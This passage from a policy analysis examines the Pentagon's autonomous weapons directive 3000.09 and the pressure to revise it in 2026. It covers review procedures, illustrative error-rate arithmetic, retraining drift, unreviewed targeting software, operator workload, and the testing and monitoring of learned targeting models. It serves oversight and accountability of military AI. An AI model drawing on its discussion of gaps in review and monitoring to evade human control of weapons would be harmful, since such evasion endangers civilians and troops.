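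Other changes gave the military more freedom. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. Automatic defenses no longer have to be at the base they protect, which Scharre notes can leave nobody nearby to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles was also new, and seems more than a minor clarification. The waiver also became easier to request, because the 2012 wording suggested that the three approving officials had to request it together.

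The 2023 version of the directive omits two safeguards from the Department of Defense's 2012 text. The first required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to choose new targets if they lost communications. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets after losing its link would still need senior review today, because it would have an autonomous mode. But the old clause required engineers to design against this danger, which would have been useful for drones facing heavy jamming.

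The second missing safeguard barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving legal review. Its loss matters less than it appears to, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services and other Pentagon bodies to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Supporters and critics mostly agreed about the directive's practical effect. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that clearer steps gave program managers a "green light", because they now knew which criteria they had to satisfy. Human Rights Watch (2023) recognized that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. A clear procedure can make it easier to approve good weapons and catch bad ones, but whether it does both depends on how strictly officials apply it.

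### How many weapons officials have reviewed

The public record of senior reviews ends almost exactly when the current directive begins. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said the directive had not required any weapon to go through senior review. In 2022, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The known number of completed reviews was therefore zero for most of the policy's first decade.

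This does not show that anyone broke the rules. Older missile defenses were exempt, most guided weapons were semi-autonomous, and more ambitious drones were often still experimental. Breaking Defense noted that the Deputy Secretary may also have waived the review for some weapons, which the 2019 statement did not rule out.

After the revision, officials stopped giving a number. A senior defense expert told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" but said the details were classified. The phrase could mean anything from an early discussion to a signed approval. The following month, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

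The department has said a little more about current use. The official quoted by NDTV in June 2026 said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The statement does not cover weapons still in development, and it may not cover missile defenses that choose targets using older software.

The directive explains how to obtain approval but does not list what officials have approved, so its text does not support Just Security's interpretation that the United States does not currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons. Lawmakers should learn more about those approvals from the yearly reports that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2025 NDAA. The public still cannot tell whether senior review has ever stopped a weapon or forced its developers to change it.

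## Whether the directive can handle AI targeting at scale

Ernst's complaint that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate" the current pace is partly wrong about the directive's history. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 partly to account for advances in AI (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023), and the new text has extra testing rules for weapons that use AI. But "pace" could mean the number of weapons, how often their software changes, how much targeting happens outside the weapon, or how many drones one person has to watch. The directive handles some of these much better than others.

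### More weapons under one approval

Senior officials review types of weapon, so their workload depends on the number of designs rather than the number of weapons ordered. If they approved a one-way attack drone that picks its own targets, the same two rounds of signatures would cover 500 drones or 480,000. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone. If an American force had as many, reviewing every type could overwhelm three busy officials, but most types would not need review because the directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand. Ernst's budget figures therefore don't show that the reviewers would fall behind.

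Errors are different, because they grow with use. Suppose that an autonomous drone attacks the wrong thing in 1 percent of its engagements. The rate is invented, and the table only illustrates the arithmetic:

| | 100 engagements | 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong attacks at a 1% error rate | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Error rate at which to expect only one wrong attack | 1% | 0.01% |
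| Tests without an error needed to show that rate with 95% confidence | About 300 | About 30,000 |

The last row is the most awkward for the Pentagon. A drone with a true error rate of 1 percent would complete 300 tests without a mistake slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so 300 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 clean tests. Some of these can be simulated, but only if the simulated battlefield resembles the real one.

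The table also treats each engagement as independent, but engagements by drones running the same software are not. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the 39 beside it may do the same. Suppose the 10,000 engagements came in 250 swarms of 40, and 1 percent of the swarms encountered something that fooled every drone. The expected total would still be 100 wrong attacks, but they would be concentrated in two or three swarms, with 40 in each.

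Drones could make fewer errors per strike than human crews but more errors in total if their low price leads the military to carry out many more strikes. If crews hit the wrong target 2 percent of the time and drones 1 percent, drones would halve the errors for any given number of strikes. That gives defenders of these weapons a good argument for replacing one strike with another, but a weaker one for greatly increasing the number of strikes, because 100 strikes by crews would produce two errors and 10,000 by drones would produce 100.

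The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but does not tie those levels to the number of weapons. The Department of Defense's list of changes that can trigger a new review of an approved weapon also omits quantity. Officials could accept a 1 percent error rate for a small specialist force and never have to reconsider it when the military ordered 10,000 more weapons. They could include a limit on numbers in their approval, but the directive does not require this.

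The directive requires monitoring in the field, which might catch an error rate higher than expected, but this monitoring may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, and three of them did not know if anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

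### Software that changes after the review

Every change to a tested weapon needs further testing, but only one that takes it outside "the scope of what was previously approved" needs new signatures, so the wording of the approval matters a great deal. If officials approve a drone only to attack one kind of air-defense radar in open desert, updates would soon fall outside that scope, while approval to attack military vehicles could cover years of updates.

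The testing rules suit conventional software better than machine learning. They require testers to identify new "operating states", such as a search mode or an attack mode, and to study how the weapon behaves in each. If engineers change how the weapon moves between states, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may order new tests of the whole system. But retraining an image-recognition model can change which vehicles a drone identifies as tanks without changing its operating states. The rules also require testers to look for "other relevant changes", which covers retraining, but they give little guidance on how to judge it.

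Small updates are the hardest case because their effects can add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each weekly update changes a drone's answers on 1 percent of a fixed set of test images. No single update looks substantial compared with the week before, but after 50 of them, the drone could disagree with the version that officials approved on up to half of the images.

A sensible trigger would therefore compare each new version with the approved one and send the weapon back for review if the difference exceeded a preset limit. Misidentifying an ambulance or a bus should count for more than misidentifying a type of tank. The under secretary for policy could probably set such a test without rewriting the directive, which already makes that office responsible for issuing guidance and keeping it suited to new technology.

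The department has adopted other rules on software changes since the hearing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Development teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software. Those records would help an investigator work out why a drone had begun to behave differently, but they do not establish when such a change requires a new approval.

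Under a memo on counter-drone weapons, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carries the Pentagon's announcement. This is reasonable for a jammer that stays the same from one base to the next, but finding out whether retraining a targeting model has created a new risk takes most of the work of a review.

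Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he wanted several suppliers because the leaderboards for AI models change every few months. Those changes would also often tempt the department to replace the model inside a weapon. The department can freeze a model, as it did when it stopped all updates to Claude after the designation. But freezing a weapon's software is dangerous too, since an enemy who learns which decoys fool it can keep using them. The directive requires AI in weapons to be quick to reprogram for this reason, so the Pentagon cannot avoid the problem by banning updates.

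### Targeting software in the command center

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the military chooses targets but did not announce the change. The new version describes current practice as a person initiating actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". In June the department announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said human judgment would stay at the center of every targeting decision.

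Much of this software would run in a command center. The directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems", and it leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the department's military dictionary. A program that ranks targets but has no warhead may therefore fall outside the directive.

In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose to close this gap by treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon. In their account, both the drone and the software that commands it can be autonomous. The drone may navigate and recognize targets by itself. The software combines sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and will eventually decide when to strike and with which weapon. They argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone, although the decision to kill is moving into the software.

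The proposed definition would cover any agent, in a munition or in software, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". A command center program that picked targets and sent drones to attack them would then need the same review as a drone that selected and attacked targets on its own.

The proposal identifies a real danger, but the current directive already covers more of it than the proposal suggests. In a destroyer's automatic missile defense, the computer that selects the incoming missile is on the ship, not in the interceptor, and the Department of Defense still treats the combination as an autonomous weapon. The directive also mentions networked defenses in which the weapon system is located away from the base it protects. Neither example suggests that target selection and detonation have to happen in the same machine.

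The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also helps, because it requires a person to select the targets. If software picks a truck and sends its coordinates straight to a drone, no person has selected the target, so the drone is not being used as a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it has little intelligence on board.

The military may, however, buy the two parts separately. The drone's program office could truthfully record that a person will enter the target, and the software's office could truthfully record that its product is not a weapon. A unit in the field might be the first to connect them. Doing so without senior approval would still break the rules, but an officer who sees a software update and a new data cable might not notice the violation.

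The directive also leaves a gap when a person approves each target. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, even if an officer clicks "accept" on every recommendation. If the software making those recommendations is not part of a weapon system, the directive's testing rules do not cover it, even though its mistakes can send drones to the wrong targets. The law of war and the department's AI principles still apply, but they do not replace a test of how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

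The new definition would not close this gap, because it too covers only software that acts without further human intervention. The CSIS paper also includes a much broader version, which would extend the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would bring in Maven and similar programs. It might also bring in route planners, intelligence summaries and logistics software, since all of these can eventually lead to a kill. Sending every one to three senior officials would leave them little time for the few systems that most need their attention.

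The department would probably do better to apply the testing rules to any software that nominates targets for attack and keep senior review for combinations of systems that attack without a person selecting the target. The testing rules would then cover cases where an officer clicks "accept" on a nominated target, without classifying every military database as an autonomous weapon.

### One operator and many drones

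At the Ukrainian ratio of three to six people per drone, a strike by 40 drones would need 120 to 240 people. The military wants software to replace most of them. Just Security quotes Anduril describing its system as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". The staff savings come largely from removing people who now look at the target, so it is hard to cut staff without adding risk.

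The imaginary swarm has 40 drones searching for armored vehicles for half an hour. If each drone finds one target and the finds are evenly spaced, a single operator has 45 seconds for each decision. If the drones arrive together and all find a target in the first two minutes, the operator has three seconds for each, which is enough time to press a button but not to check whether a vehicle is carrying wounded people.

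The revised targeting doctrine warns the military against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", according to NDTV. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly said in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that troops need to recognize when it may be inappropriate to hand a decision to a machine, instead of accepting its output by default.

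These warnings are believable, and the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft show that crews and automated weapons can fail together. But none of these sources gives the rate at which trained operators accept a bad recommendation, or how that rate changes as they supervise more drones. Officials would need both figures to decide whether one person can responsibly supervise five drones or 50.

Suppose targeting software is wrong in five of every 100 recommendations. An operator with enough time rejects four of the five, leaving one wrong strike. A rushed operator rejects only one, leaving four. With the same software and drone, a staffing decision that leaves operators rushed quadruples the number of wrong strikes.

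The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the weapon is doing, and certification that operators have had the right training. When senior officials check that a weapon allows for human judgment before it is fielded, they could insist on a demonstration in which one operator handles 40 drones and a stream of good and bad recommendations.

The directive sets no maximum number of weapons per operator and does not list a change in that number as a reason for a new review. A drone that passed its tests with one operator controlling five could be used in combat with one operator controlling 50, unless someone argued that the increase changed the drone's mission or took it outside the terms of its approval.

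More software could also help the operator. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine. A strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children, illustrates the risk. The Pentagon had announced an investigation into the strike, which Bloomberg did not attribute to AI. A program that paused an attack to flag a school would be an unusually good use of automation because it would give the operator a reason to stop and look.

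### The case for updating the definitions

Just Security argues that the directive needs an update, not an overhaul. Its categories depend on which decisions are made by a person and which by the weapon, and that distinction still holds when the technology changes. Much of the confusion comes from people who use "autonomous", "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" interchangeably, and from companies that choose whichever label wins a contract. New definitions could easily add to it.

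Its examples mostly support this. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, drones could keep flying and prioritize targets after losing their radio link, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. That looks semi-autonomous by the American definitions. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya is more disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described its potential use as an autonomous weapon against convoys and retreating fighters, while the manufacturer says an operator carries out its strikes. A better definition would not settle this dispute, because it is about what the drone did.

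The article still recommends two changes, one of which is for the Pentagon to set a clearer limit on what counts as a "specific target group". That could settle the case of the tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

The Pentagon should also explain where newer uses of AI fit, including what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Just Security accepts that autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected machines instead of any one weapon. Its view of the problem is fairly close to Bondar and Mande's, but it proposes much less rewriting of the directive.

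A related defense is that the directive is deliberately neutral about technology. It applies the same test whether a neural network or a 1990s radar seeker selects the target, and because it bans no particular weapon, it does not need a new clause for each invention. In an interview before the 2023 revision, Horowitz said that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound", according to CSIS.

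The directive is neutral about how a weapon picks targets, which is a good reason not to call it obsolete just because it predates the latest AI models. A rule written around one kind of model would have aged much faster. Neutrality is a weaker defense of how the directive handles scale, because a neutral rule could still limit how many drones one person supervises or how far the software can drift from the approved version. The directive's definitions are mostly good enough, but it lacks thresholds that would trigger another review as a weapon is used more widely and changes.

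### When slow rules cost lives

The first argument against more rules is that they could lead to more American casualties. Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee that if the United States lost its technological lead, its servicemembers would "pay the price in combat". A drone that finds its own way to a target can replace a pilot or an infantry squad. CSIS cites an F-15E that went down over Iran on 2 April 2026. Rescuing its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, many of them presumably at risk.

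Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. They recommend experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises that the military controls. Otherwise the first large trial of American autonomous weapons may take place in a war, under commanders who have never used them and rules written in a hurry.

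The argument is strongest for defensive weapons, because a base without a working counter-drone system is in danger every day the paperwork continues. Following this logic, the counter-drone memo instructs approving officials to treat delay as "an operational risk", requires a written reason for every refusal, and lets applicants notify Hegseth's office if nobody has acted within 30 days, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says the memo is meant to reform historically lengthy approval processes.

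All of this is a good reason to make reviews quick and to consider the harm that delays can do, but it does not show that Directive 3000.09 has caused the delays. No weapon was publicly known to have completed senior review in the policy's first decade, and nobody at the May hearing named one that the directive had held up. The directive also does not stop the experiments Bondar and Mande want, since early experiments do not need senior review.

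Speed can also endanger the troops it is meant to protect. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised the concern that a rapid update of the directive could put American servicemembers, allies and partners at risk. He asked how Hegseth would reduce the danger if the update shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. American soldiers would often be the people closest to a drone that picked the wrong target. A commander who had seen a drone turn back toward friendly lines might refuse to use the rest, and the rushed approval would then have saved no time.

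Delay is also more dangerous for some weapons than for others. A month's wait for a missile interceptor may leave a city exposed, but a month of extra tests on an offensive swarm that is not yet needed in any war may do little harm. A single deadline for both would be a poor rule, which is the most persuasive reason to consider Michael's idea of different risk levels.

### Would risk levels work?

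The directive already sorts weapons roughly by risk, because it exempts some from senior review. Michael's examples of a mine hunter, a mine destroyer and a space-based interceptor suggest a finer scale, but he did not define its levels.

To be useful, the levels would have to reflect what a weapon can attack, who else is likely to be nearby, how long it searches, and whether a person can realistically stop it. The type of weapon would be a bad basis, because a machine that destroys mines may be quite safe in an empty stretch of sea but dangerous in a busy harbor. The levels should also reflect how many weapons use the same software and how many each operator supervises. A drone might then be at a low level when one trained crew flies five, and move to a higher level when the military buys 10,000.

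Risk levels built this way would address much of Ernst's complaint, since growth alone would bring closer scrutiny. But they could just as easily be used to avoid that scrutiny if the office delivering the drones also assigned the levels, because it would have an incentive to rate its own products low risk. The policy office or another body without a delivery schedule should assign the levels and record its reasons.

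The counter-drone memo allows interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk". "Manageable" is so vague that an official in a hurry could apply it to almost anything. But approvals that expire would suit software that changes every week better than the directive's current approvals, which have no end date. A drone's permission to choose its own targets could lapse after six months, or after a set number of engagements, unless its developers showed that it still behaved as it did when officials approved it.

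## The order to rewrite the directive

Four months before the hearing, Hegseth had told the Pentagon to take more risks with AI. In a strategy memo to commanders and agency heads on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he called for an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that "speed wins". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what its users intend, and a poorly aligned weapon can attack the wrong target. But the memo covers everything from office software to battle management, and Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09 in it.

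He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list that includes testing and certification. He seems to have seen testing itself as an obstacle, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". But the sentence is badly written, and he may have meant obstacles that slow testing.

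Hegseth told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it. Hegseth probably did not intend this, since the directive leaves waivers of senior review to the Deputy Secretary. But he outranks the Deputy Secretary, and he did not exclude the directive from the board's powers. One sentence in an updated directive could settle whether the board can waive its requirements.

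The memo also gave the acquisition office 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. Under this clause, a supplier's usage policy could no longer prevent a use that the Pentagon's own rules allowed, leaving the law and those rules as the remaining limits. If a use broke the directive but was still lawful, the supplier would have no obvious contractual ground to object. The clause therefore made the directive more important, but Hegseth also ordered his AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

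### What Trump ordered on 5 June

The order to update the directive is a single sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required a review every year to keep up with "rapidly evolving" AI. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which has four parts:

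- **Adoption:** agencies must use AI more quickly and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".
- **Adaptation:** they must make use of commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers.
- **Assurance:** they must test AI rigorously, make sure it is reliable and controllable, and prevent any company from disabling or changing it without the government's approval.
- **Accountability:** they must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for protecting civil liberties. Wrongful strikes do not come up.

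Hegseth could use the policy on adoption to justify cutting reviews and the policy on assurance to justify adding them. Trump did not say which policy should take priority when they conflict.

He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which could make the directive stricter. Under a strict reading, a drone that picks targets after losing contact with its operator would fail, though the current directive can allow such a drone. Under a looser reading, the drone would pass if engineers could study its records after a mission and correct the software before the next one.

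The text requires only "an update" to the directive and names no provision to change, though news reports often call this an order to rewrite it. After the last update, in 2023, the department described the directive's core as unchanged, according to Garamone. Hegseth could probably comply by adding a few paragraphs on AI.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum rescinded President Biden's main order on AI in national security and its associated guidance, but it removed nothing from Directive 3000.09, whose current version stays in force until the department replaces it.

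### What Ernst and Michael got

Trump signed the memorandum 17 days after Michael told Ernst that the directive needed updating. There is no public evidence that the hearing prompted it. The memorandum is addressed to 15 senior officials and covers subjects from hiring to computing centers, so its drafters probably started work well before 19 May.

Michael got most of what he had asked for. He had expected the rules to change more often, and the directive will now be reviewed every year instead of renewed every ten. The order does not include his idea of different risk levels for different uses, but Hegseth can add it.

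Ernst got less from the order. She had asked whether the rules were keeping pace with DAWG's growth, but Trump tied the yearly review to what AI can do. Officials could follow his order exactly, find that a drone's software had barely improved in a year, and overlook that the military had bought ten times as many of the drones. The order also does not require Hegseth to publish the reviews or send them to Congress.

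Even a yearly review may be too slow. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. Frequent changes also create a problem, because officials might approve a weapon for development under one set of rules and consider it for fielding under another. They can limit that problem by reviewing the directive every year and changing it only when they find a reason to.

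### Gallego's letter

A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that if the department hurried, it could cause friendly fire and harm allied forces and civilians in countries that host American troops. A host government might respond to an incident by closing its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego thought this gave enemies a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

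He gave no example of an enemy trying this, but it is plausible, because tricking an American drone into hitting a village near an American base could do the United States more harm than shooting the drone down.

Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June:

1. How will the updated directive prevent friendly fire, including strikes based on AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to cost the United States its access to allied territory?
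3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation?
4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Who is working to limit civilian harm from these weapons and from targeting software, and does DAWG have its own staff for this?

The question about DAWG's staff is the hardest to avoid answering, because Hegseth could answer it with a number. Gallego copied Michael and DAWG's director, Marks, on the letter, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

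NOTUS reported the following week, before the deadline, that Gallego had not heard back from Hegseth's office. A defense official sent the outlet a statement citing Directive 3000.09 for the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement. If the claim is accurate, Hegseth could add it to the new version without changing how the military operates.

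Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it fields. That is a good reason to worry less about friendly fire, since no commander wants a drone that may attack his own troops. It is less reassuring about civilians, because a drone can be very effective in battle and still kill too many of them.

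### Which changes would tighten or loosen the policy

An update could tighten some parts of the directive and loosen others. The table gives one possible change in each direction for the most important parts. None of these changes is a known Pentagon proposal.

| Part of the directive | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Include command center software that picks targets | Count every enemy truck in a valley as one "specific target group" |
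| Exemptions | Let weapons that guard drones skip senior review only if they respond to fast or massed attacks | Exempt offensive weapons that attack only equipment |
| Level of approval | Add a senior official who has no delivery schedule to meet | Let the drone portfolio office approve its own weapons |
| Testing | Set maximum error rates and require new tests of the whole weapon after retraining | Field weapons first and finish testing them in combat |
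| Human judgment | Require enough time and information to check each target | Accept any commander's order to launch as sufficient |

A change in the definitions would be the easiest to miss, because the approval procedure would look as strict as before. The hypothetical swarm of 40 drones hunting armored vehicles needs senior review today. If a new definition treated all the armored vehicles in its search area as one target group, the swarm would count as semi-autonomous and skip that review.

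Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually become fully autonomous weapons. A jet ski set to attack any hostile boat in a bay could escape review in the same way.

Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue that Trump's memorandum supports their wider definition, which would cover targeting software. They reasonably cite its requirement that AI systems themselves be controllable, not only the munitions those systems direct. They also cite its language on accountability at every level of command, but that passage is about civil liberties and is a poor guide to what counts as a weapon.

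Some loosening would do little harm. Exempting a machine that destroys sea mines far from shipping would give senior officials more time to review more dangerous weapons. Letting a lower-ranking official approve a weapon could also work if that official had more time to examine the evidence and no stake in the result.

Hegseth had 90 days to update the directive, but Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. A directive issued on time would have had to be vague about those methods or would have needed changing soon afterward.

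The most serious way to loosen the directive would be to weaken its human judgment standard. Trump's order calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. A drone attack authorized by a commander can follow the chain of command even if nobody has considered whether the things the drone might attack are lawful targets. There is no public sign that Hegseth plans to replace one standard with the other, and the Senate's defense bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for AI-planned attacks.

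### What the American position in Geneva suggests

American diplomats had to take a position on several of these questions in early September, at United Nations talks in Geneva on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting safeguards from the draft, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). They removed language requiring weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", a duty to consider ethics, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The Post relied on documents and three sources familiar with the talks.

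Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of the Post's report, says the American stance might indicate how Washington will regulate its own military AI. The stance is fairly weak evidence of that. Opposing human verification of every target is consistent with the current directive, so it does not show that Hegseth wants a looser one. The objection to the word "reliable" is stranger, because Trump's memorandum requires reliable AI.

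The most likely explanation is that Washington wants to set these standards itself. The United States favors national guidelines over binding international rules, according to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. A government can reject a requirement in Geneva and still keep it in its own policy. The final text, which states adopted by consensus, also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

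Removing the ethics clause is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own targeting doctrine. The version approved in April calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them, according to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The updated directive would be an obvious place for them.

A treaty is unlikely to settle these questions for Hegseth soon. In November, countries extended the Geneva talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

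### Three months past the deadline

The 3 September deadline passed without a public release. Officials were still revising the directive in late September, according to Adevărul, and no new version or draft had surfaced by early December. None of the deadlines Vincent reported from the 30 November memo on the new drone command was for the directive. If the update was still unfinished on 5 December, it was 93 days late, longer than the time Trump had given Hegseth to write it.

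The Pentagon may have finished more than it has disclosed, since it did not announce the April targeting doctrine. Keeping the whole directive secret would be a bigger step, because the department published the 2012 and 2023 versions. But Trump also ordered a classified annex to his memorandum, which could contain some rules on weapons. The defense committees should learn of any change to the directive within 30 days, possibly before the public does.

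Gallego was worried about a rushed update, and a careful one would be better even if it arrived late. But the delay is a problem because Hegseth's January instructions to move faster are already in effect, while any new safeguards have to wait for the update.

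## Who tests and monitors the weapons

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are fairly demanding, but they only work if people with enough time and expertise carry them out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found a shortage of such people in two 2026 reports: *Weapon Systems Testing* (June), on the Pentagon's independent testing office, and *Artificial Intelligence* (October), on the Pentagon's program for responsible AI.

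### From stored images to the battlefield

A drone that recognizes its own targets would normally go through several kinds of testing:

1. **Stored data:** the developer runs the targeting model on images it has never seen and counts the targets it misses and the other things it mistakes for targets.
2. **Developmental tests:** engineers put the model in the drone and check, in simulation and on a range, that the sensors, software and warhead work together.
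3. **Operational tests:** ordinary troops use the drone in conditions as close to war as testers can make them, including jamming and decoys.
4. **Live-fire tests:** testers use real munitions to measure the damage a weapon does and the damage it can take.
5. **Monitoring:** after fielding, the military records what the drone does and compares it with the test results.

The services have their own test teams. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation sits above them, sets policy and oversees major programs, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The office's independence matters because a service that badly wants a weapon has an incentive to choose easy tests.

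The people who test DAWG's drones are less separate from the people who want them. The task force that absorbed DAWG handles both operational testing and deployment, and the portfolio office that can stop a drone is also responsible for delivering it, so an outside check would be more valuable here than for most weapons.

The service or agency that owns a system does most of the monitoring, according to GAO. The Chief Digital and AI Office provides guidance and training.

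One-way attack drones are especially hard to monitor. The drone destroys its recordings when it explodes, and jamming may stop it from sending video beforehand. The crew might know only that it went off somewhere in the search area. Without later imagery or someone on the ground, they can't tell whether it hit a military or a civilian vehicle.

### Why learned software is harder to test

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If one rule prevents a drone from attacking outside a set area, a tester can read it, try points just inside and just outside the boundary, and be fairly confident about the rest. A model trained to recognize tanks has no written rule for what a tank looks like. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the model gives the right answers on example images. A tester learns very little from reading those numbers, and so mostly has to keep trying more images.

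The model may also have learned to identify tanks partly by the mud around them, if most of the tanks in its training images stood in mud and most of the trucks were on roads. Test images from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, so the model would score well in testing but could misidentify tanks on a road.

An overall accuracy score can hide the errors that matter most. A model that correctly identifies 99 percent of 10,000 images could still misidentify every ambulance if the set contained only 20 of them. Testers therefore need to choose test cases based on how much harm an error would do, as well as how common the cases are.

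Repairs are also less predictable. A programmer can correct one line and retest the parts of the program that depend on it. Retraining a model to stop mistaking buses for troop carriers may change how it classifies other vehicles, so testers have to retest cases the old version got right.

Engineers can write an autonomous weapon's search boundary, time limit and command to break off as ordinary code, rather than having a model learn them, and test them like other software. Ordinary code is probably the best place for the most important limits, although a boundary is only as reliable as the drone's position data, which jamming can affect.

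Air Force officials told GAO that their suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on can't be sure that it excluded their test images, and the model may do well simply because it was trained on the same images.

### The Responsible AI tenets

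The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary issued a memo with six "tenets" for applying them. ExecutiveBiz's *Industry Experts Share Views on DOD's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) lists the tenets as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem and the AI workforce. Their requirements include verification and "real-time monitoring".

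The tenets are less binding than Directive 3000.09, and a project that neglects one has not necessarily violated the directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the October review for GAO, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a "department instruction", although the Pentagon had signaled that officials should implement them, KJZZ reported.

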